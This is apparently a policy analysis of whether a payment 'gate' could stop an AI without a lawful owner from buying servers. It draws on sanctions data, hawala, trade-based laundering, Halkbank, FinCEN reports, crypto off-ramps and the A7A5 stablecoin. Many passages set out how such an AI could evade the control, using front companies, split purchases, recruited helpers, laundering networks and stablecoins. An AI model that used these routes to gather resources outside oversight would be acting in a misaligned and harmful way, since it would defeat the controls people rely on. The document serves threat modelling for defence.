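### Russian banks and the euro's settlement system

The best data on a settlement system come from TARGET2, which was the euro's equivalent of Fedwire until March 2023. *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) compares daily payments to and from sanctioned Russian banks with those of unsanctioned Russian banks. Because both groups were Russian, the comparison removes influences common to both, such as the war's effect on the economy.

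| Measure against Russian banks | Change in euro inflows | Change in euro outflows |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 sanctions | −59% | −50% |
| 2022 sanctions, all kinds together | −92% | −92% |
| Exclusion from SWIFT, 2022 | −99.9% | −99.9% |
| Between the announcement and the exclusion | about −99% | about −99% |

The figure for exclusion from SWIFT is the most reliable of these. When Drott and colleagues repeated the analysis for individual pairs of banks, the effect of exclusion stayed above 99%, but the combined effect of the 2022 sanctions became indistinguishable from zero. They called the results slightly weaker, which understates the change in the combined effect.

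The data don't show whether the money went elsewhere. Drott and colleagues could see only payments in TARGET2, and they acknowledge that banks may have used other systems. Customers could also move to a Russian bank that was still on SWIFT, as Gazprombank and Alfa Bank were in March 2023. Payments by Chinese, Turkish and Baltic banks rose relative to those of Russian banks. This could mean that payments were rerouted, but ordinary trade could have had the same effect.

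### Losing messages and losing accounts

A control on an AI's payments could be placed in the messaging network or at the point of settlement, so it matters whether the damage came from losing access to messaging or to settlement. The two effects can't be separated in Iran's case. *The cost of a SWIFT kick* (Majd, 2018) estimated what the 2012 financial sanctions cost Iran's economy, but treated removal from SWIFT as part of a package.

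The Russian case is slightly more informative. Of the ten Russian banks that lost access to SWIFT, all but Rosselkhozbank also had their EU assets frozen before the data end. For some, the two measures were only a few weeks apart. VTB, for example, lost access to SWIFT on 14 March 2022 and had its assets frozen on 8 April. The 99.9% figure therefore depends heavily on a few banks and on short gaps between the two measures.

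The last row of the table shows that the banks' euro payments had almost stopped between the announcement and the exclusion, when they could still send and receive SWIFT messages, so missing messages can't explain the drop. European banks had probably decided to stop dealing with them, having learned from the announcement which banks to avoid. Drott and colleagues point out that a correspondent can take a customer's orders by secure fax, but no technology helps if the correspondent no longer wants the customer.

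Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, studied correspondent accounts directly, using data on which banks act as correspondents for which others. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, among targeted banks that reported any correspondent, the share with one for dollars fell from 87% before sanctions to 28% afterwards. The share with one for euros fell from 85% to 22%, and for pounds from 53% to 9%.

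More than a quarter of these banks kept some way of paying in dollars, usually through smaller or more distant banks. Their payments to banks in their main trading partners typically passed through about a third more links. Each extra bank does its own checks, needs funds in advance and might fail while holding the payment. When the last step takes place outside the Federal Reserve, the payment also lacks the finality of a Fedwire transfer. The summary does not include the cost of these longer routes.

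These percentages count relationships, and a single remaining correspondent might carry a lot of money or almost none. They also leave out banks that report no correspondents, and a sanctioned bank has good reason not to disclose the ones it has left.

### What SPFS, CIPS and foreign banks replaced

Russia's central bank developed its own messaging system, SPFS, after European politicians called in 2014 for the country's removal from SWIFT. By early 2022 more than 400 banks had joined, most of them Russian or from former Soviet republics, and the system carried about a fifth of transfers within Russia. Cipriani and colleagues report that the number of countries with users had risen from 12 to 52 by April 2022, when the central bank decided to keep the users' names secret. This secrecy makes the system's later growth hard to judge.

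Russia's eight years of preparation kept payment messages moving inside the country but did not secure euro payments across its border, because those also required a European bank willing to accept them.

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, can replace more than a messaging network can, because it settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. It opened in 2015 and had 1,280 participants in 103 countries by January 2022, including several Russian banks that took part through other members. In 2021 it processed payments worth about $12.7 trillion, an amount Fedwire now moves in less than three days. Most CIPS payments at that time still used SWIFT messages.

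By 2025 the yuan had become a real alternative for a few countries. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the shortest routes from Belarusian banks to more than 80% of financial institutions abroad ran through dollars or euros in 2021, and almost none ran through yuan. Four years later, dollars and euros together provided less than half of the shortest routes, and the yuan provided about 20%, more than the dollar alone. Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar moved in the same direction. Elsewhere the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point. These figures describe the length of available routes, so they don't show how much lost business the yuan recovered.

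An earlier shift between currencies took even longer. Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry (2025), in *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit*, found that the dollar's share of international banks' claims on Russia fell from 65% in 2014 to 25% in 2021, while the euro's share rose from 20% to 45%. No rule required lenders to avoid dollars. The move to euros gave little protection, because the EU imposed much harsher sanctions in 2022.

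Many banks in third countries held back from taking on the remaining business because of secondary sanctions, which punish an outsider for dealing with the target. The 2018 ultimatum to Swift was a threat of this kind. A bank in Turkey or Kazakhstan may break no local law by handling a Russian payment, but it could lose its dollar accounts, which are usually worth far more to it than one Russian customer.

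Matvos and Neiman found that unsanctioned banks in the four heavily sanctioned countries did not take over from the sanctioned ones, but lost dollar, euro and pound correspondents too. The Becker Friedman Institute attributes this to correspondents' fears of secondary or future sanctions and to the cost of checking payments, without saying how much each contributed. The sanctioned banks also lost some of their yuan correspondents, which suggests that banks outside the West were worried as well.

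Drott and colleagues found little spillover onto other Russian banks. Their data end in March 2023 and cover only euro payments, so the pressure may have spread later or shown up mostly in other currencies. The United States was still using the threat in September 2026, when Onramp reported a new campaign against banks that handle Iranian money.

### Merchants who depended on three banks

Closing accounts worked better against sellers of counterfeit goods who advertised through spam email. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, bought drugs, replica watches and software from websites advertised in spam and traced which banks received the card payments. The sellers used thousands of web addresses and could replace a blocked one cheaply within minutes, but just three banks handled payments for about 95% of the advertised goods in the study.

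*Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) followed such merchants for two years while brand owners tried to get their bank accounts closed. The brand owners made test purchases to identify the bank receiving the money, then complained to the card networks. The networks pressed the bank, which closed the account. The merchants lost sales while they looked for a replacement.

Replacing a lost account was slow, partly because several organisations had to agree. A merchant needed a bank, acceptance by the card network, and usually a payment processor. The checks could take days or weeks. Few banks would knowingly accept a merchant that had been cut off, since the card networks could fine a bank that did. Banks also withheld part of a risky merchant's takings to cover refunds, so a merchant that lost its account might lose that money too.

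The customers were an even bigger obstacle. Someone buying cheap pills online will type in a card number but probably won't wire money to a stranger. To switch to another form of payment, the merchants needed thousands of customers to agree to use it. Iran had to persuade only a few Chinese oil buyers, each of whom stood to gain from a large deal.

The merchants couldn't hide a new account for long either, because they had to accept orders from the public. An investigator could place an order, see which bank took the payment and complain again.

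### What carries over to an AI

Iran and Russia had oil to sell, central banks that could build or join new payment systems, and governments that could negotiate with China. An AI has none of these. Without a lawful owner, it would be closer to the spam merchants, because it would have to offer money, work or stolen goods to suppliers that have plenty of other customers.

But an AI would also need far less money than a state. The $50 million of servers costs about as much as Iran earns from oil in half a day, at the round price above. A month's rent for 1,000 GPUs equals about 25 minutes of that income. A correspondent bank too small to matter to Russia could be enough for an AI, so the large falls in Russian payments are weak evidence of whether a single buyer could find a way to pay.

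An AI's speed would shorten only some of the delays. It could apply for hundreds of accounts at once and search for willing banks in many countries, but it could not make a bank finish its checks sooner or a correspondent bank trust a new customer. Those were the slow steps for the spam merchants, and INSTEX never obtained that trust. An AI could avoid some of these delays by opening accounts early, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves did nine months before they needed them.

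The largest difference is that sanctions depend on names. Correspondent banks stopped dealing with the Russian banks because governments had published a list. An AI behind a front company would not be on any list, so a bank in a third country would have little reason to refuse its money. Secondary sanctions against banks that help such buyers would be hard to enforce for the same reason. A government could threaten foreign banks that refuse to apply the gate at all, but that would mean a dispute with those banks' governments over every large payment.

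A gate is also less disruptive than sanctions, because a gated buyer keeps its account and waits a few days, whereas a sanctioned bank has to find another payment route. A company that buys openly would often prefer to wait. If the cap held up its purchases for months, it could pay from a foreign subsidiary instead, and the German evidence suggests that many companies would do so if only one bloc had a gate.

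An AI may find it harder to replace its suppliers than its bank. The spam merchants depended on cards because their customers paid by card, and an AI buying computing would have to use a form of payment its supplier accepts. Large cloud providers and chip makers generally want ordinary bank money from a customer they can identify. If they refused payments from systems without a gate, a foreign account would do little for a front company.

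## Moving value through hawala and trade-based laundering

A supplier that insists on ordinary bank money may not ask how the buyer got it. Two long-established methods can move value into the buyer's country, and then into the buyer's account, without a matching bank transfer. Hawala is a network of brokers who pay out money in one place against a debt in another and settle among themselves later. Trade-based laundering moves value by misstating the price, quantity or nature of traded goods. If either method could carry large sums quickly and cheaply, a gate on bank transfers would do little more than change the route the money takes.

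### A debt between two brokers

Suppose a woman in New Jersey wants to send $1,000 to her brother in Delhi. She gives the cash to a local broker, who messages a partner in Delhi, and the partner pays the brother in rupees from his own cash. The New Jersey broker now owes the Delhi broker $1,000. A week later, a family in Delhi wants to pay $900 towards a student's rent in New Jersey. The family gives rupees to the Delhi broker, the New Jersey broker pays the landlord in dollars, and the debt falls to $100. Customers have sent $1,900 between the two countries, and no money has crossed the border.

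Unlike the netting on CHIPS, this leaves no payment orders for a gate to check. The only records are the brokers' messages and ledgers.

The debts rarely cancel out completely, because migrants usually send home more than their families send back. If the New Jersey broker takes in $100,000 a week for Delhi and pays out $30,000 a week for customers there, his debt grows by $70,000 a week. After ten weeks, his partner in Delhi has paid out $700,000 more than he has taken in, and he will eventually run short of cash.

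In *The Role of Hawala and Other Similar Service Providers in Money Laundering* (2013), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes several ways to settle such a debt. The brokers can send cash by courier, ship goods, pay one of the partner's bills or bring in a third broker who owes one of them money. Often they use a bank. Swedish authorities told FATF that Swedish brokers typically add up a month or so of transactions and send the difference abroad in one lump sum through a Swedish bank.

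A gate could catch the lump sum, but its operator would see only one broker paying another, not the customers behind the payment. The $700,000 in the example is also below a $1 million threshold. Even if the gate held the payment, the brother in Delhi would already have had his money for weeks. A gate could slow hawala only by blocking settlement until the brokers ran out of cash, and they could still settle using couriers or goods.

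### How much hawala carries, and how fast

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much money moves through hawala. Of the 21 countries that answered FATF's question in 2013 about the scale of unregulated hawala, 13 could give no estimate. Some others put its share of their remittance market at 10% to 50%, but FATF considered these figures anecdotal. Brokers mostly handled small sums for individuals, though some sent large business payments. Hawala can be much more important where banks are weak. FATF cites a 2005 World Bank estimate that it facilitated 80% to 90% of economic activity in Afghanistan.

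Some countries reported that brokers charged 25–50% of what a bank would charge and delivered the money within hours, or two days at most. FATF warned that hawala may not be cheap outside the routes where banks and large remittance companies struggle to operate. Hawala is probably also no longer faster than banks between major financial centres, because most payments on Swift's network now reach the destination bank within minutes. But for a buyer whose bank payment would be held for two days, a broker who pays out the next day is still faster.

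The newest official findings suggest that criminals can now move much larger sums. FATF (2026) gathered evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions, and over 80% of those that responded named underground banking and hawala among the main channels for professional money launderers. That figure reflects officials' judgements and doesn't measure how much money moves through these channels. According to Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes ‘money laundering as a service’*, FATF cautions that authorities detect too little of the activity to measure how common it is.

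One network in the new report processed about €500 million in eight months, mostly for drug traffickers. That is roughly €14 million a week, or $16 million if a euro is worth $1.15. At that rate, the network would need about three weeks to move $50 million for servers, even if it had no other customers. The cap and hold would spread the same purchase over 16 days. The network may have been able to carry more than it did, and a buyer could use several networks at once. Still, this very large criminal operation moved money at about the pace the gate would allow.

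Nearly 70% of respondents described a shift towards "digital hawala", in which brokers coordinate through encrypted messages or purpose-built apps and sometimes settle with each other in stablecoins. According to Moonstone, some jurisdictions also reported AI tools that manage accounts held by recruits or generate transactions that look legitimate. An AI could probably do this work well, but many schemes still need people to collect, carry and pay out cash.

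### Goods on an invoice

In trade-based laundering, the value travels in the goods. Suppose an exporter in Dubai ships phones worth $1.5 million to a company in Texas and invoices it for only $1 million. The Texas company pays the invoice and sells the phones for $1.5 million. It has gained $500,000 from Dubai, although the only bank transfer between the two went from Texas to Dubai.

A gate might hold that $1 million payment, but the company already has the phones and loses nothing by paying late. The extra $500,000 arrives as sales revenue from American customers, perhaps in hundreds of small payments. Invoicing goods for more than they are worth does the opposite, moving value in the same direction as the payment. The full sum would then reach the gate, along with an invoice that appears to explain it.

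The aim in both cases is to move money, and the trade is a means of doing so, as the accounting firm Ecovis explains in *Trends and developments of trade-based money laundering*. The firm was summarising *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020), the main official study of the method, by FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of government units that collect and analyse reports of suspicious transactions. When FATF published the study, it warned that the method is hard to recognise, particularly for people who don't understand how it works. *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2021), a companion list of warning signs published a few months later, calls the method one of the most complex and widely used forms of money laundering.

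The goods limit how much value can move. In the example, shipping $1.5 million of phones moves $500,000, so moving $50 million at the same discount would take $150 million of phones. Someone has to buy them, ship them, clear them through customs and find customers. The cycle could take weeks by sea, or days by air if the goods are light and easy to sell. A larger discount would move more value per shipment but would be easier for a customs officer to notice.

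If an AI wants computing power, the traded goods could be the servers themselves. A backer abroad could ship $50 million of servers to a front company and invoice it for $5 million, so the front company would get the servers without making a large payment. But the backer must have acquired the servers somewhere, so this moves the problem to whoever sold the chips. A customs or export-control officer, not a settlement operator, would have the best chance of noticing.

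### Halkbank and Reza Zarrab

The largest well-documented case combined false trade records, gold and ordinary bank transfers. US prosecutors accused Halkbank, a Turkish state-run bank, of secretly moving $20 billion of restricted Iranian funds. Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026) reports that they alleged the bank converted oil revenue into gold and cash, and documented food shipments that never took place to justify transfers of oil money. Such money could be used to pay for food sold to Iran.

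According to the Greek news site Zougla, the alleged transactions ran from 2012 to 2016, almost exactly when Iran's main banks were cut off from SWIFT. Spread over four or five years, $20 billion is $11 million to $14 million a day. A buyer with access to that money could have paid for the $50 million of servers every four or five days.

The American case began with the 2016 arrest of Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader, according to Haberler's *Halkbank'ın ABD'deki Davası Düştü* (2026). Zarrab pleaded guilty to bank fraud, money laundering and conspiracy in 2017, then testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Halkbank executive. A US court convicted Atilla in 2018, and he returned to Turkey the next year after serving most of a 32-month sentence. He denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged the bank itself in 2019, alleging it had used front companies and money-service businesses in Iran,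 Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*.

Halkbank pleaded not guilty and spent years arguing that a state-owned bank was immune from prosecution. The US Supreme Court let the case proceed in October 2025, but no trial followed. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges if the bank stayed out of transactions that benefit Iran and let an outside firm review its compliance. Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. TRT World's *Türkiye's Halkbank and US agree on settlement, potentially ending years of litigation* reports that the US attorney's letter to the judge cited national security and Turkey's help in arranging a ceasefire and the release of hostages in Gaza. The judge dismissed the case on 17 June 2026.

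The $20 billion therefore remains an allegation against the bank, although Zarrab's plea and Atilla's conviction support much of the story. If the allegation is true, the scheme is poor evidence that anyone can move billions without banks, because a large bank was at the centre of it. It is better evidence that a genuinely signed attestation can be false. If a gate had required a signed statement of each transfer's purpose, Halkbank would have supplied one that said "food".

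An AI would have trouble copying the scheme. Iran had oil revenue and something to offer a state bank, and the bank's government objected to the prosecution at the highest level. A front company with $50 million might find a corrupt bank employee, but it probably wouldn't find a bank willing to risk its access to dollars.

### The $312 billion in FinCEN's analysis

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports that banks and other businesses must file about suspicious activity. For *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, published in August 2025, it analysed 137,153 of these reports from 2020 to 2024, which described about $312 billion in suspicious activity in total.

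These networks solve the brokers' problem of unbalanced debts by serving two groups with opposite needs. Drug traffickers have cash in the United States and want its value elsewhere. Some Chinese citizens want dollars abroad but may transfer only $50,000 a year out of China. The network takes the traffickers' cash and sells the dollars to the Chinese customers, in what US investigators call mirror transfers. The two groups often don't know about each other. Because both use the network repeatedly, it can keep supplying dollars inside the United States without bringing them in from abroad.

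The $312 billion is a total of reported activity, not an estimate of how much the networks laundered. The true amount could be higher or lower. FinCEN warns that the total can include attempted transactions, lawful activity, transfers between accounts, and money both entering and leaving an account. Some reports update earlier ones, so the same dollars can appear several times. Some describe events before 2020, because FinCEN selected reports by filing date. FinCEN also searched for customers with Chinese passports and for certain keywords, so it may have missed helpers of other nationalities. The total also leaves out activity that nobody noticed or reported.

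Although the figure is large for crime, it covers five years of filings and equals only about 7% of what Fedwire moves in a day. The average report was for about $2.3 million, but the median was $86,000, far below any threshold discussed so far.

Only 512 reports, covering $9.7 billion, used the term "trade-based money laundering". These figures are an undercount, because FinCEN found signs of it in other reports. The goods were usually phones, other electronics and luxury items that recruits bought in the United States for resale abroad.

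Banks and credit unions filed 85% of the reports. Large cash deposits were the most common reason for suspicion. A report informs investigators but doesn't by itself stop the money. After FinCEN issued a related advisory, it received over 500 further reports describing about $7.1 billion, including some transactions from as far back as December 2018. If a bank took that long to report an AI's front company, the company would have been using its servers for years.

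### Hawala and trade compared with a gate

The table rates both routes on the four measures of substitution. The entries for trade-based laundering rely partly on the phone example, because officials have published no general figures for its speed or price.

| Measure | Hawala and underground banking | Trade-based laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Usually small sums, but about €500 million in eight months for one network | Limited by the goods: about $150 million of phones to move $50 million |
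| Speed | Hours to two days, if the paying broker has the cash | Days by air or weeks by sea, plus time to sell the goods |
| Cost | On some routes, 25–50% of a bank's charge in 2013 | Shipping, duties and losses on resale |
| Visibility | Banks may see cash deposits and lump sums, but rarely the customers | Banks and customs see the paperwork, but may not know the true value |

Hawala is therefore no slower than a gated payment and not necessarily more expensive, so the fourth premise has to rely on hawala's smaller capacity. Hawala is probably too small to move $50 million, at least for a new customer, but probably large enough to move $500,000. Trade-based laundering can move more, but a buyer without an existing import business would usually be better off waiting 16 days.

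A hawala broker can deliver value to a front company in Texas, but the company still has to pay for the servers, and a chip supplier is unlikely to accept cash. Once the money is in a bank, any payment above the threshold has to pass the gate. Brokers would help against a gate mainly by hiding where the money came from. An owner who split a purchase among several front companies to get around the weekly cap could use brokers to fund them all without leaving a record that connects them.

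A company that buys openly has little use for hawala or trade-based laundering. Either might save it a few days, but its auditors would find the payments, and in most countries it would be dealing with an illegal business. An AI without a lawful owner could use these methods to turn stolen money into cash and pay people with it, so they may be more useful to it for hiring people than for buying chips.

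### Whether the need for people slows an AI

Both routes need people to carry cash, sign for containers and hold accounts. This should slow an AI more than writing messages or making payment orders does, because a courier takes as long to make a delivery for an AI as for a human criminal. Relying on people also adds risks that software doesn't. A broker can keep the money, and a customer with no legal identity can't sue him. An accomplice can also testify, as Zarrab, a central figure in the alleged Iranian scheme, did for the prosecution after his arrest.

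An AI could hire an existing network instead of building one. In 2013, FATF noted that criminal networks made large transfers between people who didn't necessarily share a background. By 2026 it was describing professionals who sell laundering as a commercial service, with help from lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents. FinCEN's advisory, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks Flagged as ‘Severe Threat’ by FinCEN*, attributes the Chinese networks' success to their speed and willingness to absorb losses on a client's behalf. A client of such a network needs money and a way to communicate, but may not need to prove that it is human.

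The people at the bottom of a laundering network may not know whom they work for either. FinCEN found 20,282 reports about customers who said they were Chinese students, covering about $13.8 billion, and considers students vulnerable to recruitment by networks that need many bank accounts. An AI could recruit people in the same way, much as Lobstar Wilde found strangers for its small tasks, and it could talk to hundreds of candidates at once.

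This makes helpers easier to find, but the AI would still need many of them. The reports about students average roughly $680,000 each. If one helper could handle that much, moving $50 million would take about 75. The average is only a rough guide, since one report can cover several people and count the same money twice. If each of the 75 has an independent 2% chance of alerting the police or a bank, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁷⁵, or about 78%. With five helpers, it is under 10%. One alert might expose only a single account, but it would give investigators a lead. So intermediaries probably limit an AI, mainly by making large sums riskier to move, while small sums can move almost as freely as they do for other criminals.

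An AI could also avoid moving money across borders by earning it where it plans to spend it. The closest documented case is North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities and pass much of their pay to the North Korean government. The employers pay wages into accounts that appear to belong to ordinary employees, so there is no large transfer to check.

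American helpers receive the company laptops and keep them running so that the workers seem to be in the United States. In 2025, a federal judge sentenced one helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison over a scheme that involved more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million in about three years. The scheme's income averaged about $470,000 a month, roughly a quarter of the monthly rent for 1,000 GPUs.

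An AI able to do the jobs itself could hold many more at once than a team of human workers, and wouldn't have to wait for anyone to finish a shift. It would still have to pass interviews and identity checks, and would need someone at a real address to receive the laptops. Investigators found more than 90 laptops in Chapman's home.

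## Cryptocurrency and stablecoins as another route

Unlike hawala and trade-based laundering, cryptocurrency doesn't need people to carry cash, ship goods or open accounts, as long as the money stays in crypto. A program can create its own account in a fraction of a second, receive money there and send it abroad without going through a bank. The difficulties start when the program has to pay a seller who wants dollars.

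### A $50 million payment on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record of who holds which coins, with copies kept by many independent computers. Each account, called an address, has a secret key, and anyone with the key can spend the account's coins. To make a payment, the owner signs an order with the key and sends it to the network. The computers check the signature and the balance, but not the owner's identity, then add the payment to the record. After that, nobody can reverse the payment without controlling most of the network.

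Suppose a front company has $50 million in a US bank and tries to buy its servers through cryptocurrency. It wires the money to an exchange, a business that sells crypto for bank money. The exchange sends coins to the company's address, and the company sends them on to another address. If the server seller wants dollars, the company then needs an off-ramp, a business or person that exchanges crypto for bank money, cash or goods. The off-ramp wires $50 million to the seller.

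The company has now made two large bank transfers instead of one, and a gate could hold both. So crypto helps a buyer who already has it, or who can convert into and out of it in countries without a gate, but not one who starts with dollars in an American bank and has to pay in dollars.

Who can stop the money depends on where it is and on the kind of coin.

| Stage | Bitcoin | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|
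| Bank money goes to an exchange | Bank, settlement operator, exchange | The same |
| An exchange holds the coins for a customer | Exchange | Exchange or issuer |
| Coins move between two private addresses | Nobody, in practice | Issuer |
| An off-ramp pays out bank money | Off-ramp, its bank, settlement operator | The same, plus the issuer |

Unlike Bitcoin, a stablecoin has an issuer. The largest issuer is Tether, whose USDT tokens were worth over $186 billion in total by early 2026, according to Protos' *Iran’s central bank stacked $507M USDT last year, report* (2026). A blockchain program called a smart contract records the balances of a token like USDT. The issuer can freeze the tokens at a particular address by setting the contract to refuse any transfer from that address.

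A stablecoin could therefore have its own check on large transfers. Every transfer already goes through one program, and Project Mandala's test tokens showed that such a program can block a transfer that lacks valid proofs. But a threshold alone would be easy to evade, because addresses are free and a buyer could split $50 million into 51 transfers of under $1 million within minutes. To apply a weekly cap, the issuer would have to know who controls each address, which the blockchain doesn't record.

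### Marino and Juels's argument

Marino and Juels, who published their paper in 2025 and revised it in 2026, argue that agents with crypto can do kinds of harm that agents with bank money can't. They start from three properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government can halt a payment or close an account.
- Immutability: once the network has accepted a payment or a smart contract, nobody can usually undo it.
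- Pseudonymity: the record is public, but it lists addresses and not people.

In the paper's main example, someone tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The authorities may be unable to identify the agent. Even if they find it and shut it down, the contract can keep taking money from new victims.

A fourth property, which matters more for hiring, is that a smart contract can lock up a reward and pay it automatically when somebody meets the conditions, so a supplier doesn't have to trust the buyer. This could help an AI hire couriers and other helpers who might otherwise worry about working for a stranger they can't sue. However, the contract has to verify that the conditions have been met. This is fairly easy for a digital product, such as a file or a password, but for a delivery of servers the contract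 would have to rely on somebody's attestation that they arrived, like the attestations a gate would need.

Marino and Juels conclude that access to crypto should itself count as a dangerous capability, because getting crypto is "virtually indistinguishable" from getting resources. The comparison holds only if the people who sell the resources accept crypto.

The contrast with bank money is also smaller for large payments than for everyday ones. Marino and Juels point out that banks can often reverse a payment made in error, but a Fedwire transfer is final, as it was in the theft from Bangladesh Bank. The remaining difference is that stolen dollars always sit in an account at a bank that can choose to freeze them, while no bank holds bitcoin at a private address.

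Marino and Juels accept most of the usual objections to their argument, which are that anyone can trace payments on a public ledger, that issuers can freeze stablecoins, and that cryptocurrency has to be converted into ordinary money to be of much use. They agree that these limits would make the harms milder, but they also list ways around the controls. A user can choose an exchange that barely checks its customers, a stablecoin with lax rules, or a mixer, which pools many people's coins to hide where each came from. The disagreement is mostly about how well the controls work, and Russia, Iran and North Korea have all tried to get around them.

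### How A7A5 replaces a correspondent bank

A7 is a Russian payments company that the state-owned bank Promsvyazbank (PSB) and a fugitive Moldovan businessman, Ilan Shor, set up in 2024. It uses a rouble stablecoin called A7A5. Crypto Valley Journal's *A7A5* describes a typical payment, relying on TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto and sells compliance tools:

1. A Russian company deposits roubles at PSB and receives A7A5 tokens from Old Vector, a company in Kyrgyzstan.
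2. It sends the tokens to a trading partner abroad over a public blockchain.
3. The partner swaps them for USDT on Grinex, an exchange also registered in Kyrgyzstan.
4. The partner sells the USDT for local currency.

No sanctioned Russian bank takes part in the cross-border steps, so the token replaces a correspondent bank. But the third step requires someone to trade USDT for a rouble token, and the fourth requires an off-ramp to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

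Estimates of how much A7A5 has moved vary a lot. *Rus ruble stablecoini A7A5 Batı yaptırımlarına rağmen büyüdü* reports that CertiK, a blockchain security company, counted more than $110 billion in total transfers. That total counts a token every time it moves, so $1 million transferred ten times adds $10 million. CertiK found only $6.1 billion of trading between A7A5 and USDT, which is a better guide to how much value users could spend outside Russia. If this trading covers the same 16 months as CertiK's count of wallets, it averaged about $90 million a week. A buyer who could use the whole market could then pay for the $50 million of servers in about four days.

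CertiK also says that A7A5 has no central mechanism for freezing tokens and that only Russian and Kyrgyz developers control its smart contracts. This suggests that the developers could still interfere with the token, but would not do so at the request of a Western court.

Western governments instead restricted transactions in the token and dealings with the people, organisations and platforms around it. The EU banned transactions in A7A5 from November 2025. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned 18 people and organisations and applied rules designed for banks to the network, according to CryptoSlate's *UK treats crypto network like a sanctioned bank*. In July the EU banned dealings with 14 more crypto platforms. Elliptic, another seller of compliance tools, says the token's volume then fell by 96% and the token lost its fixed value against the rouble, according to the Bulgarian news site Money.bg.

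Two weeks later, PSB's head boasted that almost $140 billion had passed through A7A5 since its launch. He and Elliptic can both be right, because a total since launch never goes down, even if trading has nearly stopped. Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, is therefore mistaken to conclude that one of them must be wrong.

A7 has survived its token's decline, if Elliptic's figure is right. The United States sanctioned the company as a transnational criminal organisation on 1 October 2026. Two weeks later, Russia's finance minister, energy minister and first deputy prime minister joined its board, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministers Join Board of Key Trade Payments Firm A7* (2026).

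A7 can survive without the token partly because much of its business uses ordinary banks. The Kyiv Independent's *U.S. Treasury cracks down on Russian shadow banking network funding Iran* says A7 works through "sub-agents" in other countries, which falsify trade documents so that payments look like normal business. A7 claims to have handled $91.5 billion by January 2026, or about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. More than $17 billion passed through the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network*. That is about $220 million a week, more than twice the estimated trade between A7A5 and USDT, though the comparison is rough because some payments may have used both.

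### From Garantex to Grinex

Garantex was the main Russian exchange for this sort of business before Grinex. The United States first sanctioned it in April 2022 (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World's Largest Darknet Market*), but it kept operating for almost three years. On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domain and froze more than $26 million in crypto, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

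Within days of the seizure, Telegram channels with ties to Garantex were advertising Grinex, which had nearly the same interface. The Hacker News (2025), citing TRM Labs' research, reports that Grinex's owners had registered it in December 2024, three months before the seizure. Garantex customers who had lost money received the same amount in A7A5, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*, and by August Grinex had handled billions of dollars.

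Replacing a large exchange took only days because somebody had prepared the replacement in advance. The Bangladesh Bank thieves had also prepared their accounts beforehand.

Sanctions were only part of the reason Grinex eventually failed. The United States sanctioned it in August 2025, and it was still operating the following spring. In April 2026 it stopped taking deposits by bank card, and less than two weeks later it went offline after hackers stole over 1 billion roubles, about $12 million, from its customers. Money.bg describes it as the only large exchange for A7A5, so a fairly small theft did more damage to a $100 billion token than a year of government measures. Users of such a route have to account for the risk of losing an exchange this way.

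Other off-ramps have come back under new names too. In October 2025 FinCEN cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian business, from American banks. In its announcement, reproduced in NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates*, FinCEN called Huione a critical node for laundering the proceeds of North Korean thefts. It has since proposed extending the rule to H-Pay and any other successor, because Huione was trying to get around it.

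### Iran's purchases and Tether's freezes

Iran has mostly used USDT, which its issuer, Tether, can freeze. Elliptic estimates that Iran's central bank bought at least $507 million of it in the spring of 2025, using about 50 wallets (*Iran turns to stablecoins to stabilize the collapsing rial*, Crypto Valley Journal). Most of the tokens went to Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, where the bank probably sold them to support the rial. In June 2025 hackers stole $90 million from Nobitex, and the bank began moving its USDT to another blockchain and exchanging it for other assets, according to Protos.

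Tether's freezes have had very mixed results. In September 2025, Israel listed 187 wallets that it attributed to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. About $1.5 billion in USDT had passed through them. Tether froze 39 of the wallets, which held about $1.5 million, or 0.1% of that amount. But in April 2026 it froze $344 million in two wallets at the US Treasury's request, according to CoinGeek's *US sanctions Iran wallets, freezes $344M USDT*. Tether says it froze about $550 million linked to the Iranian government during 2026, according to Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian broadcaster.

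Freezing wallets is probably much more effective against savings than against payments, because money that passes through a wallet in an hour has left before anybody has worked out whose wallet it is. An AI that slowly built up $50 million in USDT would be taking a large risk, but one that received and spent $500,000 at a time would risk much less.

An issuer also needs a reason to freeze funds. Tether acted because governments had named the Revolutionary Guards and linked particular wallets to them. As with sanctions, an AI's front company would not be on any list. Anyone running the tracing software could see a new address spending heavily, but many honest traders also use new addresses this way.

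Iran has also tried a limit similar to the weekly cap. In September 2025 its central bank barred each person from buying more than $5,000 of stablecoins a year. Advertisements soon appeared offering cash to people who would lend their ID numbers. A gate's weekly cap could create a similar market for people willing to pose as owners.

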